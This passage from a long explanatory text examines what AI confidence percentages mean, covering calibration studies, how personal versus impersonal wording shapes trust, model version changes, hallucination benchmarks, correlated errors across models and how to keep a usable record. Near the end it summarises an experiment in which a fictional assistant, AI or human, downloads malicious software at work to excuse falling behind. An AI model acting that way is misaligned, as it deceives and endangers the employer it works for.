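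Real use of AI is usually more like the second experiment, with less feedback, so a written correction is more valuable than experience alone. The same would be true of a human advisor who kept a long enough record.

### Do corrected figures change decisions?

Better figures are useful only if people act on them. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) gave 150 people a series of rain forecasts and asked how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. Another 175 people decided whether to approve loans, before and after seeing an AI system's estimated chance of repayment. Some participants saw a neural network's original figures, and others saw figures corrected by isotonic regression.

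The correction cut calibration error from 8.9 points to 0.8 for rain and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans. Participants didn't trust the corrected system more, and their decisions followed its figures about as closely as before.

Recalibration may still be useful despite this result. The original figures weren't badly wrong, and each group had only 30 to 35 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. It also measured how closely decisions followed the figures, which can stay the same while the decisions improve. If someone cancels a picnic whenever the chance of rain is above 70%, correcting a misleading 75% to an accurate 60% will lead to a better decision without making that person any more responsive to forecasts.

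Nizri and colleagues found that people's decisions followed calibrated figures more closely when the researchers adjusted those figures to offset a bias in how people treat probabilities. According to prospect theory, an account of how people make risky choices, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. If they treat a stated 90% as 80%, a system can display 90% when the real chance is 80%.

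But the displayed figure is then deliberately wrong. It might help someone who decides intuitively, but it would mislead anyone who compares it with a threshold, such as the 95% in the example of the $950 mistake. A system that adjusts its figures this way should tell users and also give them the calibrated value.

Software can also apply the threshold, so that the decision doesn't depend on how someone feels about the number. Shen did this with Qwen2.5-14B on the misconception questions, sending any answer with a corrected figure below 70.2% to a person. In one case, the model gave a wrong answer about domestic violence law and stated 90% confidence in it. The correction lowered that to 69.6%, so the answer went to a person. The model handled 43.6% of the questions alone and got 14.2% of those wrong, compared with 21.5% when it answered all of them.

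## Establishing what the percentage refers to

In Shen's example, recalibration lowered the stated confidence on a question about domestic violence law from 90% to 69.6%. The new number is better, but anyone who acts on it has to know what it is a percentage of. It could be the chance that the answer is right, the share of the answer that is accurate, or how closely the answer follows its source, and people read AI confidence in all three ways. Even those who choose the first reading can mistake a fact about many answers for a fact about the one in front of them.

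### "I am 70% certain" and "there is a 70% probability"

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky distinguished between internal and external uncertainty. Someone who can't remember whether Lithuania is south of Latvia has internal uncertainty, because they lack knowledge that other people have. Someone betting on tomorrow's football match has mainly external uncertainty, because the match could go either way. Fox and Ülkümen (2017), in *Comment on Løhre & Teigen (2016)*, recount Kahneman and Tversky's suggestion that wording can reveal which kind a speaker has in mind. "I am 70% certain" expresses internal uncertainty, while "there is a 70% probability" expresses external uncertainty. External uncertainty has two forms, since a forecaster can judge the match from the current strength of the teams or from how often one has beaten the other before.

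Erik Løhre and Karl Halvor Teigen tested how listeners respond to the personal and impersonal wordings in five studies published in 2016. *"I am uncertain" vs "It is uncertain"* (Juanchich, Gourdon-Kanhukamwe and Sirota, 2017) reports that participants thought a new treatment needed a probability of at least 60% in the impersonal wording before anyone should recommend it to a patient, but about 69% in the personal one. A figure of 65% would therefore be high enough only in the impersonal wording. The studies didn't consistently find that either wording made the speaker seem more knowledgeable.

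"I am 70% certain" and "there is a 70% probability" differ in two ways, because one has "I" and "certain" where the other has "there is" and "probability". Fox and Ülkümen varied these separately. They asked 192 people to rate eight sentences, all giving an 80% chance of rain tomorrow, on two scales from 1 to 4. One scale ran from the speaker's own opinion to objective facts, computation or consensus. The other ran from "most of the current signs point to rain" to "it usually rains after signs like these". These are the averages for four of the sentences:

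| Sentence | Objective | Based on similar days |
|---|---|---|
| I am 80% certain | 2.22 | 2.28 |
| It is 80% certain | 3.04 | 2.28 |
| I think there is an 80% probability | 2.01 | 2.46 |
| There is an 80% probability | 3.12 | 2.38 |

Across the eight sentences, removing the "I" raised the objectivity rating by about 1 point but had no reliable effect on the second rating. Replacing "certain" or "sure" with "probability" or "chance" raised the second rating by only 0.13. So impersonal wording makes a number sound much more objective without making people think anyone has counted similar cases.

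Juanchich and colleagues object that "I think there is an 80% probability" expresses doubt twice, which makes it a poor match for "there is an 80% probability". The two "certain" sentences avoid this problem but still differ by 0.82.

In one experiment, Juanchich and colleagues gave 256 French speakers a stranger's football predictions, worded either "I am almost certain" or "it is almost certain", with similar versions for weaker predictions. People thought both wordings conveyed the same probability but found the "it" versions more informative and more statistical. In another experiment, with 81 students, an expert seemed more knowledgeable when he said "I", and a novice when he said "it". Perhaps listeners value an expert's personal judgment but want a novice to report something other than his own opinion.

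Whether a speaker says "I am" or "it is" is weak evidence of where their doubt comes from, though. When Juanchich and colleagues asked 212 people to describe the chances of a dice roll, where the uncertainty is almost purely external, almost half chose "I am". People also tended to copy whichever form the other speaker in a conversation had just used.

### Why impersonal doubt sounds more competent

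*When leaders disclose uncertainty* (Løhre and Teigen, 2023) tested how the wording of uncertainty affects judgments of leaders. Participants read about a chief executive or health minister who chose between two options after saying either "it is quite uncertain" or "I am quite uncertain" which was better. They then rated the leader's competence on a scale from 1 to 7. In the first study, with 259 people, leaders who said "it is" averaged 4.69 and those who said "I am" averaged 3.82. In the second, with 632 people, the averages were 4.10 and 3.58. When leaders expressed certainty instead, the wording made no reliable difference.

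A third study, with 221 people, found no significant difference between the two wordings. Across their experiments, Løhre and Teigen estimated the advantage of the impersonal form at d = 0.45 standard deviations, with a wide plausible range of 0.16 to 0.74. With an effect of 0.45, a random person who read "it is uncertain" would give a higher rating than a random person who read "I am uncertain" about 62% of the time.

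In the fourth study, 187 people compared two managers directly. They thought the one who said "it is uncertain" was somewhat more competent and the one who said "I am uncertain" was more honest, with a larger difference in honesty (d = 0.84). Impersonal doubt seems to protect a speaker's reputation for competence by attributing the uncertainty to the situation rather than the speaker. These experiments used phrases like "quite uncertain" rather than percentages, so they don't show that "there is a 70% probability" would have the same advantage.

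### Which reading an AI's figure encourages

Based on Fox and Ülkümen's evidence, people would probably take a screen that shows "pneumonia, 87%" as closer to a fact or a calculation than to an opinion, because it doesn't say "I". A chatbot that writes "I'm 70% sure" uses the personal form, even though its number might come from the same process. "Confidence: 70%" falls in between, because it uses a word for a personal feeling but doesn't mention a person. All the speakers in these experiments were human, so how far the effects carry over to AI is a guess.

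A percentage can also suggest more precision than it has. People often use round numbers when they don't know the exact value, and listeners understand "50%" as approximate. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* points out that a figure like 52% implies the speaker had a reason not to say 50%. A classifier outputs 87% because that is the result of its calculation, whether or not its figures are reliable to within 20 points. The review warns that users may therefore trust a language model's number more than they should.

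Users may also believe that machines in general are objective. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar designed a 2026 experiment partly around that assumption. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes how 477 people tried what they thought was a new AI health assistant, which gave them false information, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy. People found the false claims more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. Liao and Sundar think this is because a conversational style weakens another common belief about machines, that they lack human intuition and judgment.

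If they are right, a chatbot can benefit from seeming both objective, because it is a machine, and understanding, because it talks like a person. But the experiment varied the chatbot's style. It didn't measure whether people thought the chatbot was objective, and it didn't show them any percentages. A small warning icon wasn't enough to make people more skeptical. Nearly half of those who were given a button to verify the claim clicked it, and trust fell only among those who did, some of whom may already have been suspicious.

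### What people think "85% confident" means

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how people read AI confidence. It draws on interviews with eight AI users aged 16 to 29, a survey of 1,000 American users and an experiment with 5,151 more.

The interviewees all wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, and most preferred a percentage to a label such as "high confidence". But they disagreed about what the percentage measured, and several changed their interpretation during the interview. Each reading leads to a different conclusion:

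| How someone reads "85% confident" | What they might conclude |
|---|---|
| The chance that the answer is right | About 15 in 100 such answers are wrong |
| The share of the answer that is accurate | Most of it is usable, but parts are wrong |
| The share that comes from the cited source | It is about as reliable as the source |
| A sign that the AI has checked its answer | There is no need to check again |

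The first two readings are easy to confuse, and they can differ a lot for a long answer. Suppose an answer contains ten claims, each with a 97% chance of being correct, and that errors are independent. The chance that all ten are correct is 0.97^10, or about 74%. A system could therefore report 74% for the whole answer or 97% for a typical claim in it, and both would be right. Someone who reads the 74% as the share of claims that are correct will expect two or three mistakes, but the average number of mistakes in such an answer is 0.3.

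In the survey, 79% of people said it was important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health advice, and 77% said the same about legal matters. Yet asking the AI for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways to check an answer. People were more likely to look for other information online or read the sources the chatbot provided.

In the experiment, each participant saw a screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some screenshots showed high or low confidence, as a percentage (85% or 30%), a label or a phrase in the answer. Others showed source icons alone or nothing extra. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers 3.77 on average and that of low-confidence answers 3.62. The average ratings of right and wrong answers differed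 by about the same amount.

These are small effects for such a large difference in confidence. The low-confidence answers still scored well above the middle of the scale, which suggests that people didn't read 30% as a 30% chance of being right. Many participants may have judged the answer for themselves or barely noticed the indicator. Percentages also produced slightly less initial trust than plain confidence labels, so a number didn't automatically make the chatbot seem more authoritative.

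Participants then learned whether the answer was right. After that, whether they had seen an indicator, and which kind, no longer reliably affected their trust. Among those who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by an average of 0.45 points on a five-point scale if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. Sah and colleagues similarly found that human advisors' confidence mattered much less once people had feedback.

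Trust fell further after high confidence (0.57 points) than after low confidence (0.41), averaged over right and wrong answers. Warren and colleagues think that people judge a confident error especially harshly because the indicator led them to expect a right answer. The larger fall could also mean that high confidence had raised trust to begin with, and that trust ended at roughly the same level in both cases. The June 2025 experiment measured impressions of a single screenshot, so people who use a chatbot daily and act on its answers may respond differently.

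### Is a stated percentage only text?

The way a model produces a percentage limits what the figure can mean, whatever users take it to mean. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild, 2026) makes the strong claim that, because a stated percentage is generated text, it only imitates the way people write when they feel sure or unsure, and doesn't reflect how often such statements prove correct. On this view, any calibration has to come from outside, for example through temperature scaling. All three authors are affiliated with a company that promotes a different kind of model for numerical decisions, so they have an interest in the conclusion.

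There is some evidence that a language model may sometimes write "95%" partly because people often do. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* counted percentages in several collections of text and found that 100% was especially common in newspaper articles, often in quotations from people expressing certainty, while 50% was more common in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers. Percentages that were common in the text also tended to be common in language models' answers, though the relationship ranged from very weak to moderate. The paper couldn't determine whether the models had been trained on those collections.

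A percentage can be informative even if it is only text. A weather forecaster's "70%" is also only words, but it is informative if it changes with the chance of rain. Similarly, a language model's percentage can be informative if it depends on something inside the model that relates to the answer.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a connection in four models. Each model first answered 1,000 difficult multiple-choice questions, with no option to decline. The researchers computed a confidence figure from the model's token probabilities and separately asked it to rate its answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They then asked the questions again and allowed the model to decline.

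OpenAI's GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions the second time. It answered 69.1% of the rest correctly, compared with 63.7% of the full set the first time. Its confidence the first time predicted which questions it would decline much better than question difficulty did. A 10-point rise in the token-probability figure made it about 12 points less likely to decline, and it was equally likely to answer or decline when that figure was about 77%.

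To test whether confidence caused the behavior, the researchers altered the internal activity of another model, Google's Gemma 3 27B. They identified how its activity differed between correct answers with high confidence and those with lower confidence, then added or subtracted that difference while the model worked on 500 other questions. The model declined to answer 66.5% of them under the strongest shift towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest shift towards high confidence.

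Token probabilities again separated right answers from wrong ones better than the model's stated confidence rating did. But in all four models, the stated rating helped predict which questions the model would decline, even after Kumaran and colleagues controlled for token probabilities. They conclude that both measures only partly capture a richer internal signal. This is evidence that a model's stated confidence is connected to the processes that determine its behavior.

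The internal signal does not necessarily indicate whether the answer is right. In Gemma, a score based on the activity just before the answer was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one only 59% of the time. A percentage could accurately reflect what happens inside a model and still be a poor guide to whether the answer is right, just as a person can accurately report feeling certain and be wrong.

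Sometimes a model's internal activity contains much more useful information than its stated percentage. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tested a smaller Gemma model on 1,000 trivia questions. It gave close to maximum confidence 97.7% of the time, although it got only 57.2% of the questions right. These are the chances that each measure would rank a right answer above a wrong one:

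| Measure | Chance of ranking the right answer higher |
|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 55% |
| How concentrated the token probabilities were | 70% |
| A separate program reading the model's internal activity | 81% |

Cacioli then retrained the model on examples labelled with how often it had answered each question correctly in ten attempts. The first version failed because a filter had removed nearly all the low-confidence examples. Without the filter, the chance for the stated percentage rose from 55% to 77%, but the model now gave almost every answer either 5% or 95%, and it answered fewer questions correctly. This second version wasn't in the original plan and needs repeating, but its result fits what Steyvers and colleagues found when they trained larger models in a similar way.

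Vandeventer and colleagues' argument describes a model that has learned only to imitate text. It applies much less to a model whose developer has scored its percentages against results, as Damani and colleagues did, because that model has had a chance to learn how often it is right. An ordinary user can't tell from the number which kind of model produced it. Without a record of how often a model's 70% answers turn out to be right, the safest reading of "70%" is that the answer is more likely to be right than one the same model marks 50%, and even that needs checking.

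### Why a calibrated figure isn't a fact about one case

Suppose that there is such a record, and that it shows the figure to be perfectly calibrated. It is tempting to conclude that the next answer marked 70% has a 70% chance of being right. In one sense it does, if the user knows nothing else about it. But the answers may be a mixture, as the accountant's tax answers were:

| Answers marked 70% | Number | Right | Success rate |
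|---|---|---|---|
| Routine questions | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Unusual questions | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 70% |

The mixture matters for decisions. Suppose following a right answer saves $40 and following a wrong one costs $60, so an answer is worth following if it has more than a 60% chance of being right. A user who relies on the 70% will follow all 100 answers and gain 70 × $40 − 30 × $60 = $1,000. A user who can recognize the routine questions will follow only those answers and gain 45 × $40 − 5 × $60 = $1,500. The first user loses $500 on the unusual questions, even though the 70% was calibrated and the user applied the right threshold.

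The percentage given for a question depends on which other questions someone groups it with. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Splitting the groups further doesn't lead to a single true probability. The routine questions could themselves be a mixture of easier and harder ones. A treaty either was or wasn't signed in 1912, so a detailed enough description of that case would leave nothing uncertain.

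For the same reason, two equally good models can give one person very different probabilities. Imagine that two hospital models predict whether patients will be readmitted within a year. One uses only the patient's age, and the other only whether the patient lives alone. There are 100 patients in each of four groups:

| Patients | Readmitted | Model using age | Model using living situation |
|---|---|---|---|
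| Older, living alone | 75 | 60% | 60% |
| Older, living with others | 45 | 60% | 30% |
| Younger, living alone | 45 | 30% | 60% |
| Younger, living with others | 15 | 30% | 30% |

Both models are perfectly calibrated. Of the 200 older patients, 120 (60%) were readmitted, as were 120 of the 200 who lived alone. If a figure above 50% counts as a prediction of readmission, each model is right for 65% of patients. But for an older man who lives with his daughter, the model that uses age gives a risk of 60%, and the model that uses living situation gives 30%. Both figures are correct, because each is the readmission rate for a different group he belongs to. Among patients who match him on both traits, the rate is 45%.

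A doctor's 60% also depends on which patients she is comparing him with, but he can ask her what she took into account and tell her about his daughter. With an AI figure, the user has to find out what was considered and adjust for what was left out. To do this, the user needs to know what counts as a right answer, which past cases the figure has been checked on, and what they know about this case that the system didn't. If the user knows something important that the system didn't, the figure is a starting point to adjust. A doctor who saw only the first model's 60% would have good reason to go lower for the man who lives with his daughter.

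### Should models express doubt as people do?

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* proposes that language models should imitate some of the ways people communicate doubt. People use fairly consistent expressions for similar levels of confidence, adapt to the listener and can often explain why they are unsure. They also use vague words when their doubt is vague. If a model has no good basis for choosing between 65% and 75%, "probably" may be more honest than "71%".

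The review cites research in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%, so a reader can't compare the word with a 60% threshold. Several studies have also found that speakers tend to prefer giving probabilities in words, although listeners tend to prefer receiving them as numbers.

People also hedge for other reasons, such as to be polite to a boss or to avoid blame. If a model copied those habits, its expressions of uncertainty would be harder to interpret, and the confidence it expresses already varies with the role that a prompt gives it. The researchers say that they don't want models to seem more human, only to reduce the risks that arise because people treat them as human anyway. It may be difficult to do one without the other. People might credit a chatbot that says "I'm not sure" with honesty, as Løhre and Teigen's participants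 did with managers, and Liao and Sundar found that a conversational style made people more likely to believe false claims.

The case for imitating human advisors is strongest for consistency and explanation. A model should use the same expression for the same level of confidence and say which part of an answer is doubtful. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees similarly wanted the uncertain parts in bold, with a request to check them. A model can do both without giving up numbers or sounding like a person.

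A system can also show which cases its percentage is based on, which human advisors rarely do. The accountant's software could replace "I'm 90% confident" with "Of 80 tax answers marked 90%, 60 were right." Without the "I", this wording sounds objective, and the tone is justified because the sentence identifies the cases behind the figure. The accountant can then consider whether her client's question belongs with those cases.

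## Checking which model, version and prompt produced the figure

The accountant's record of 80 tax answers helps with her next client only if the same system is still answering. She would hardly think to check this with a human advisor. An advisor may learn new things or get careless over the years, but keeps most of their knowledge and habits, so their track record stays relevant from one client to the next.

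An AI system's record applies to a particular setup. The setup includes the model version, which a company can update while keeping the same product name and chat window. It also includes the system prompt, the standing instructions that whoever runs the service adds before the user's first message. Many models also have an effort setting, which controls how much they reason before answering. Changing any of these can alter both the answers and the confidence figures, and the user may see no difference on the screen.

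A model can also be replaced quickly. On September 9, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had tied for first place on its main index. By November 17, the company had results for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, its page on the older model, now marks it as deprecated and recommends the new one. If the accountant had spent September checking 400 of GPT-6 Astra's answers, her record would have been out of date about two months later. One name can also cover two models. Artificial Analysis listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with an "Opus 4.8 Fallback", which suggests that a different model answers some requests.

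### When an update breaks what users have learned

People who use a system for a while learn where it tends to go wrong, and an update can make that knowledge useless even if it makes the system more accurate. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, imagine a doctor who has learned to trust a 95% accurate program's predictions about elderly patients. The developer replaces it with a program that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, and the doctor keeps trusting the predictions about them.

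The researchers tested this with an online game in which workers and an AI called Marvin labelled 150 objects as defective or not. A worker could accept Marvin's recommendation, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Or the worker could compute the answer, which was always correct but earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so accepting everything also earned nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

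Halfway through, some workers got a new version of Marvin, with its accuracy raised to 85%. They did better than before if the new version made no new kinds of mistake, but if it did, they ended up doing worse than workers who had kept the old, less accurate version.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a worker knows exactly which 20 of 100 objects the old Marvin gets wrong. She accepts its answers on the other 80 and earns $3.20. The new Marvin gets 85 objects right, but only 70 of the 80 she trusts it with. If she carries on as before, she earns

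70 × $0.04 − 10 × $0.16 = $1.20

Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score as the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right. Here it is 70 ÷ 80, or 87.5%. They trained simple classifiers on 200 examples and new ones on 5,000 to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital. The new classifiers all performed better overall, but their compatibility scores were only 40% to 76%. Adding a penalty for new errors during training raised the scores and, up to a point, reduced performance only slightly.

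These were small classifiers from 2019, and players were learning when to trust answers, not confidence figures. Later work suggests the same thing, though. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) describes how people's performance with a system drops after an update and recovers as they relearn what to expect. It argues that relearning may take longer when users can't tell what changed. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites one study in which users often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse, and another in which telling users about an update helped repair trust after failures. So users may well keep judging a new release by the old one's record, especially if nobody announces the change.

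### How much current releases differ

Releases differ widely on *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). It has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models have no search tools and are told to answer only if they are confident, because declining is better than being wrong. The test's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers a model gave, divided by the number of questions it failed to answer correctly, which also includes partly correct answers and admissions that it didn't know.

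These rates, all from an updated set of questions, come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026):

| Model | Developer | Effort setting | Guessed when it didn't have the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Max | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | Max | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Max | 50% |
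| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Max | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | High | 4% |

A rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of a model's answers are wrong, because it leaves out all the questions the model got right. For three of the models, the scores that Artificial Analysis published are enough to work out roughly what happened on every 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Right answers as a share of right and wrong ones |
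|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 96% |

Claude Opus 5.5 got the most questions right, but Argon was more likely to be right when it gave an answer. Users might prefer Argon if they can look things up elsewhere and Opus if they can't. The questions are deliberately hard, so all three models should do better on everyday ones.

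The test measures how often models guess, not how well calibrated they are, since it doesn't ask them for percentages. A model that guesses on 59% of the questions it can't answer could be well calibrated if it marks every guess "about 20% likely", while one that rarely guesses might be overconfident, stating 99% for everything it does answer. Still, releases behave very differently when they lack an answer, so there is little reason to expect their percentages to mean the same thing.

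A company's last release is also a poor guide to its next one. Google released Argon at the end of September (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026) and Carbon four weeks later. Carbon's guessing rate was nearly three times Argon's, although it also got 10 more questions in 100 right. At OpenAI, the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, then rose again with GPT-6.2 Astra. Chance probably doesn't explain changes this large, because Jackson and colleagues found that overall scores hardly varied when they ran the same model ten times.

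Comparisons like these are only fair if the test stays the same. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that were public or had become too easy, and added new ones. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* notes that most models' overall scores fell as a result, even though the models had not got worse. The 92% and 51% for OpenAI's models come from the old question set, so they don't belong in the table above.

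The effort setting matters too, but more reasoning doesn't always improve the score. On the old questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 44 overall at high effort and 43 at the next setting up. The labels also vary between companies. "High" was Argon's top setting, whereas OpenAI's models have at least two settings above it.

It also helps to know who measured the figure. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's launch announcement first gave GPT-6 Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2% and then, about three hours later, 2%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers represented its best estimate of the model's performance. Artificial Analysis' figure for the same model that month was 51%. The two companies' figures can't be measures of the same thing, so a "hallucination rate" is of little use without its definition.

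### Does rewording the question change the figure?

A small change of wording seems to have little effect on a stated percentage. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and models with between 7 and 123 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They worded the instructions in ten ways, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and compared the confidence figures whenever the answer stayed the same. Stated percentages typically varied by 1 point on science questions and 2 points on general knowledge questions.

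This steadiness is not very reassuring, because the stated percentages also barely moved when the answer changed. Xia and colleagues had the models answer each question ten times with some randomness. When two answers to a question meant different things, their stated percentages differed by only about 3 points more than when they meant the same thing, or 7 points more on the general knowledge set. Two conflicting answers usually can't both be right, so a useful figure should differ between them. Figures based on token probabilities separated them better, by 17 to 20 points, but also varied more when the instructions changed. The stated percentages, though very steady, had a calibration error of 61 points on the general knowledge questions.

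Accuracy can depend heavily on the prompt, at least in small models. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) rephrased prompts, reordered instructions or added examples for ten models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. When judging whether a text was positive or negative, Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, was 8 percentage points more accurate with its best prompt than with its worst. For Mistral-7B, which has nearly twice as many parameters, the gap was 50 points. Across the ten models, size didn't reliably predict how sensitive a model was to such changes.

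On a hard test with ten options per question, the five models studied most closely got 16% to 29% of answers right, but their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal made less than 10 points of difference for four of the five.

If wording changes a model's accuracy but not its stated confidence, the same figure will mean different things under different prompts. Suppose a model gives 90% with either of two prompts, but 80 of 100 such answers are right with an accountant's prompt and only 60 with her colleague's. Her record would mislead him even though they use the same release. The two audits give a reason to check for this but don't prove that it happens, because they used mostly different models and neither tested the leading models of late 2026. They also made fairly small changes to the prompts, whereas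 a company's system prompt can run to pages and tell the model what role to play.

Karmakar and Chatterjee found two other problems that could mislead anyone testing a model. On three of the five tests, Mistral-7B almost never gave a confidence figure that software could read when prompted with one of the wordings. When a prompt asked for reasoning before the answer, measured accuracy on a science test fell from about 80% to 14%, because the scoring program read only the first character of the reply. Fixing the scoring recovered nearly all of the loss. If results collapse after a change of prompt, it makes sense to read some of the replies before attributing the drop to the model.

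### Why a second opinion may add little

A user who doubts an AI's answer can ask again or try a different model, much as a patient who doubts a diagnosis can see another doctor. Agreement between the two opinions is weaker evidence if both sources tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose that an advisor is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions for which both answers are equally likely beforehand. A second advisor is just as accurate and makes errors independently of the first. Both will be right 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, and both will be wrong 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. They therefore agree on 68% of questions, and when they agree, the chance that they are right is

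0.64 ÷ 0.68 = 94%

If the second advisor repeats all of the first one's errors, they always agree, and the chance stays at 80%. In between, agreement helps a little:

| Share of the first advisor's errors that the second repeats | Chance of being right when they agree |
|---|---|
| 20% (independent) | 94% |
| 60% | 86% |
| 100% | 80% |

Asking the same model again can be close to the bottom row. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) examined 81 wrong trivia answers that Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, had repeated when asked again. Further asking fixed two, and starting a new conversation fixed none. Telling the model the right answer fixed 75% to 95%, depending on the phrasing, but a user who knows the right answer doesn't need to ask. Suggesting an answer is also risky, because a plausible wrong one often made the models abandon a correct one. In follow-up tests on four models,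 the largest with 32 billion parameters, every method that didn't give the model the answer fixed fewer than 15% of such errors.

The confidence figure can also change as a conversation continues, without the answer improving. As the exchange went on, Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell even when its accuracy stayed the same, while a figure based on its token probabilities often rose. A record built from first replies may therefore not apply to later ones.

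Two different models are more independent than two runs of one model, but they can still share many errors, even when different companies made them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Independent models would agree a third of the time on a question with three equally tempting wrong options. A model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed more than 99% of the time, though there is no publicly known link between them. More accurate models also tended to agree on errors more often, so switching to better models may not make their errors more independent.

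*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but picking out that model each time would have required already knowing the answer.

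The trivia teams in Gor and colleagues' tournaments ran the same risk. They revised their answers mostly because the agents agreed, but agents built by different people can still make the same mistakes.

Human experts share mistakes too, for example if they trained at the same school or read the same outdated textbook. A patient can ask two doctors where they trained, but few users could find out what two models have in common.

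A second model is more useful for finding doubtful answers than for confirming good ones. In the middle row of the table, the two advisors disagree on 16% of questions, and each is right on half of those. So disagreement lowers the first advisor's chance of being right from 80% to 50%, while agreement raises it only to 86%. The accountant could run every question through two models from different companies and check the ones where they disagree.

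### Judging all AIs by one

People seem to blame AI systems in general for what one of them did. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, told participants about an assistant, either an AI or a human, who downloaded malicious software at work to have an excuse for falling behind. In a comparison story, the assistant downloaded ordinary software. In the first experiment, with 720 people, the bad behavior lowered opinions of the assistant's whole group, whether that was chatbots or human assistants. In the second, with 684 people, the assistant had a name, and participants rated AIs or humans in general. The AI's behavior still lowered opinions of all AIs, but the human's no longer affected opinions of all humans.

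That experiment was about morals rather than accuracy. Manoli and colleagues also describe work by Longoni and colleagues that is more relevant to confidence. In 13 experiments with more than 3,000 people, an AI's wrong decision about government benefits affected opinions of other AIs more than an official's wrong decision affected opinions of other officials.

Generalizing from one model to others is partly reasonable. If one model gets a question of Colombian law wrong, the others are more likely to get it wrong too. But models bluff at different rates, from 4% to 59% on one test. Someone whose chatbot was confidently wrong last year may now distrust a system that rarely guesses, or may keep trusting a familiar product name after the company has replaced the model.

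### What a fixed release makes possible

The features that make an AI's record fragile also make it easy to build. With 6,000 test questions, an observed success rate of 80% is accurate to within about 1 percentage point. For a consultant with the same success rate on 50 checkable predictions, the margin is about 11 points. Everyone who uses the same release in the same way can share one record, while each consultant needs a separate one.

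An accountant can put the same questions to an old and a new release of an AI system and see exactly which answers changed. A consultant who is asked last year's questions again will remember some of them, so her answers are harder to compare. A person's record stays useful for longer, but on balance the comparison favors the AI, at least for users who know when the system has changed and are willing to test it again.

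### What to record and when to retest

The accountant's record should contain enough detail for someone else to repeat her test:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Release and test date | The provider's full name for the release, tested on 3 November |
| Effort setting | High |
| Prompt | Full text of the system prompt and of the question template |
| Tools | Web search off |
| Type of figure | Stated percentage, requested after the answer, in a new conversation |
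| Questions | 400 client questions on income and inheritance tax, in English |
| Scoring | Checked by hand, with partly correct answers counted as wrong |
| Result | Of 80 answers marked 90%, 60 were right |

If one of the first five rows changes, she should retest before relying on the result and refit any correction based on it. If her provider lets her stay on a fixed release, she can choose when that happens.

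To catch unannounced changes, she can keep 100 of the questions and run them every month. Answers vary a little even when nothing has changed, so she should run the set twice on the first day. If 4 answers differ between those two runs, and a month later 19 differ from the first run, she has good reason to repeat the full test.

She should compare the answers one by one, because the total can stay the same when individual answers change. If the system gets 75 of the 100 right both times, it may still have fixed 10 old errors and made 10 new ones, possibly on the questions where she had learned to trust it. She should also retest when the tax rules change, even if the system hasn't, because the model may still be giving last year's answers.

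## Working out how much weight to give the figure in three cases

The accountant knows that answers her model marks 90% are right 75% of the time. But she can't tell from her record what to conclude when she herself doubts a claim that the model rates at 90%.

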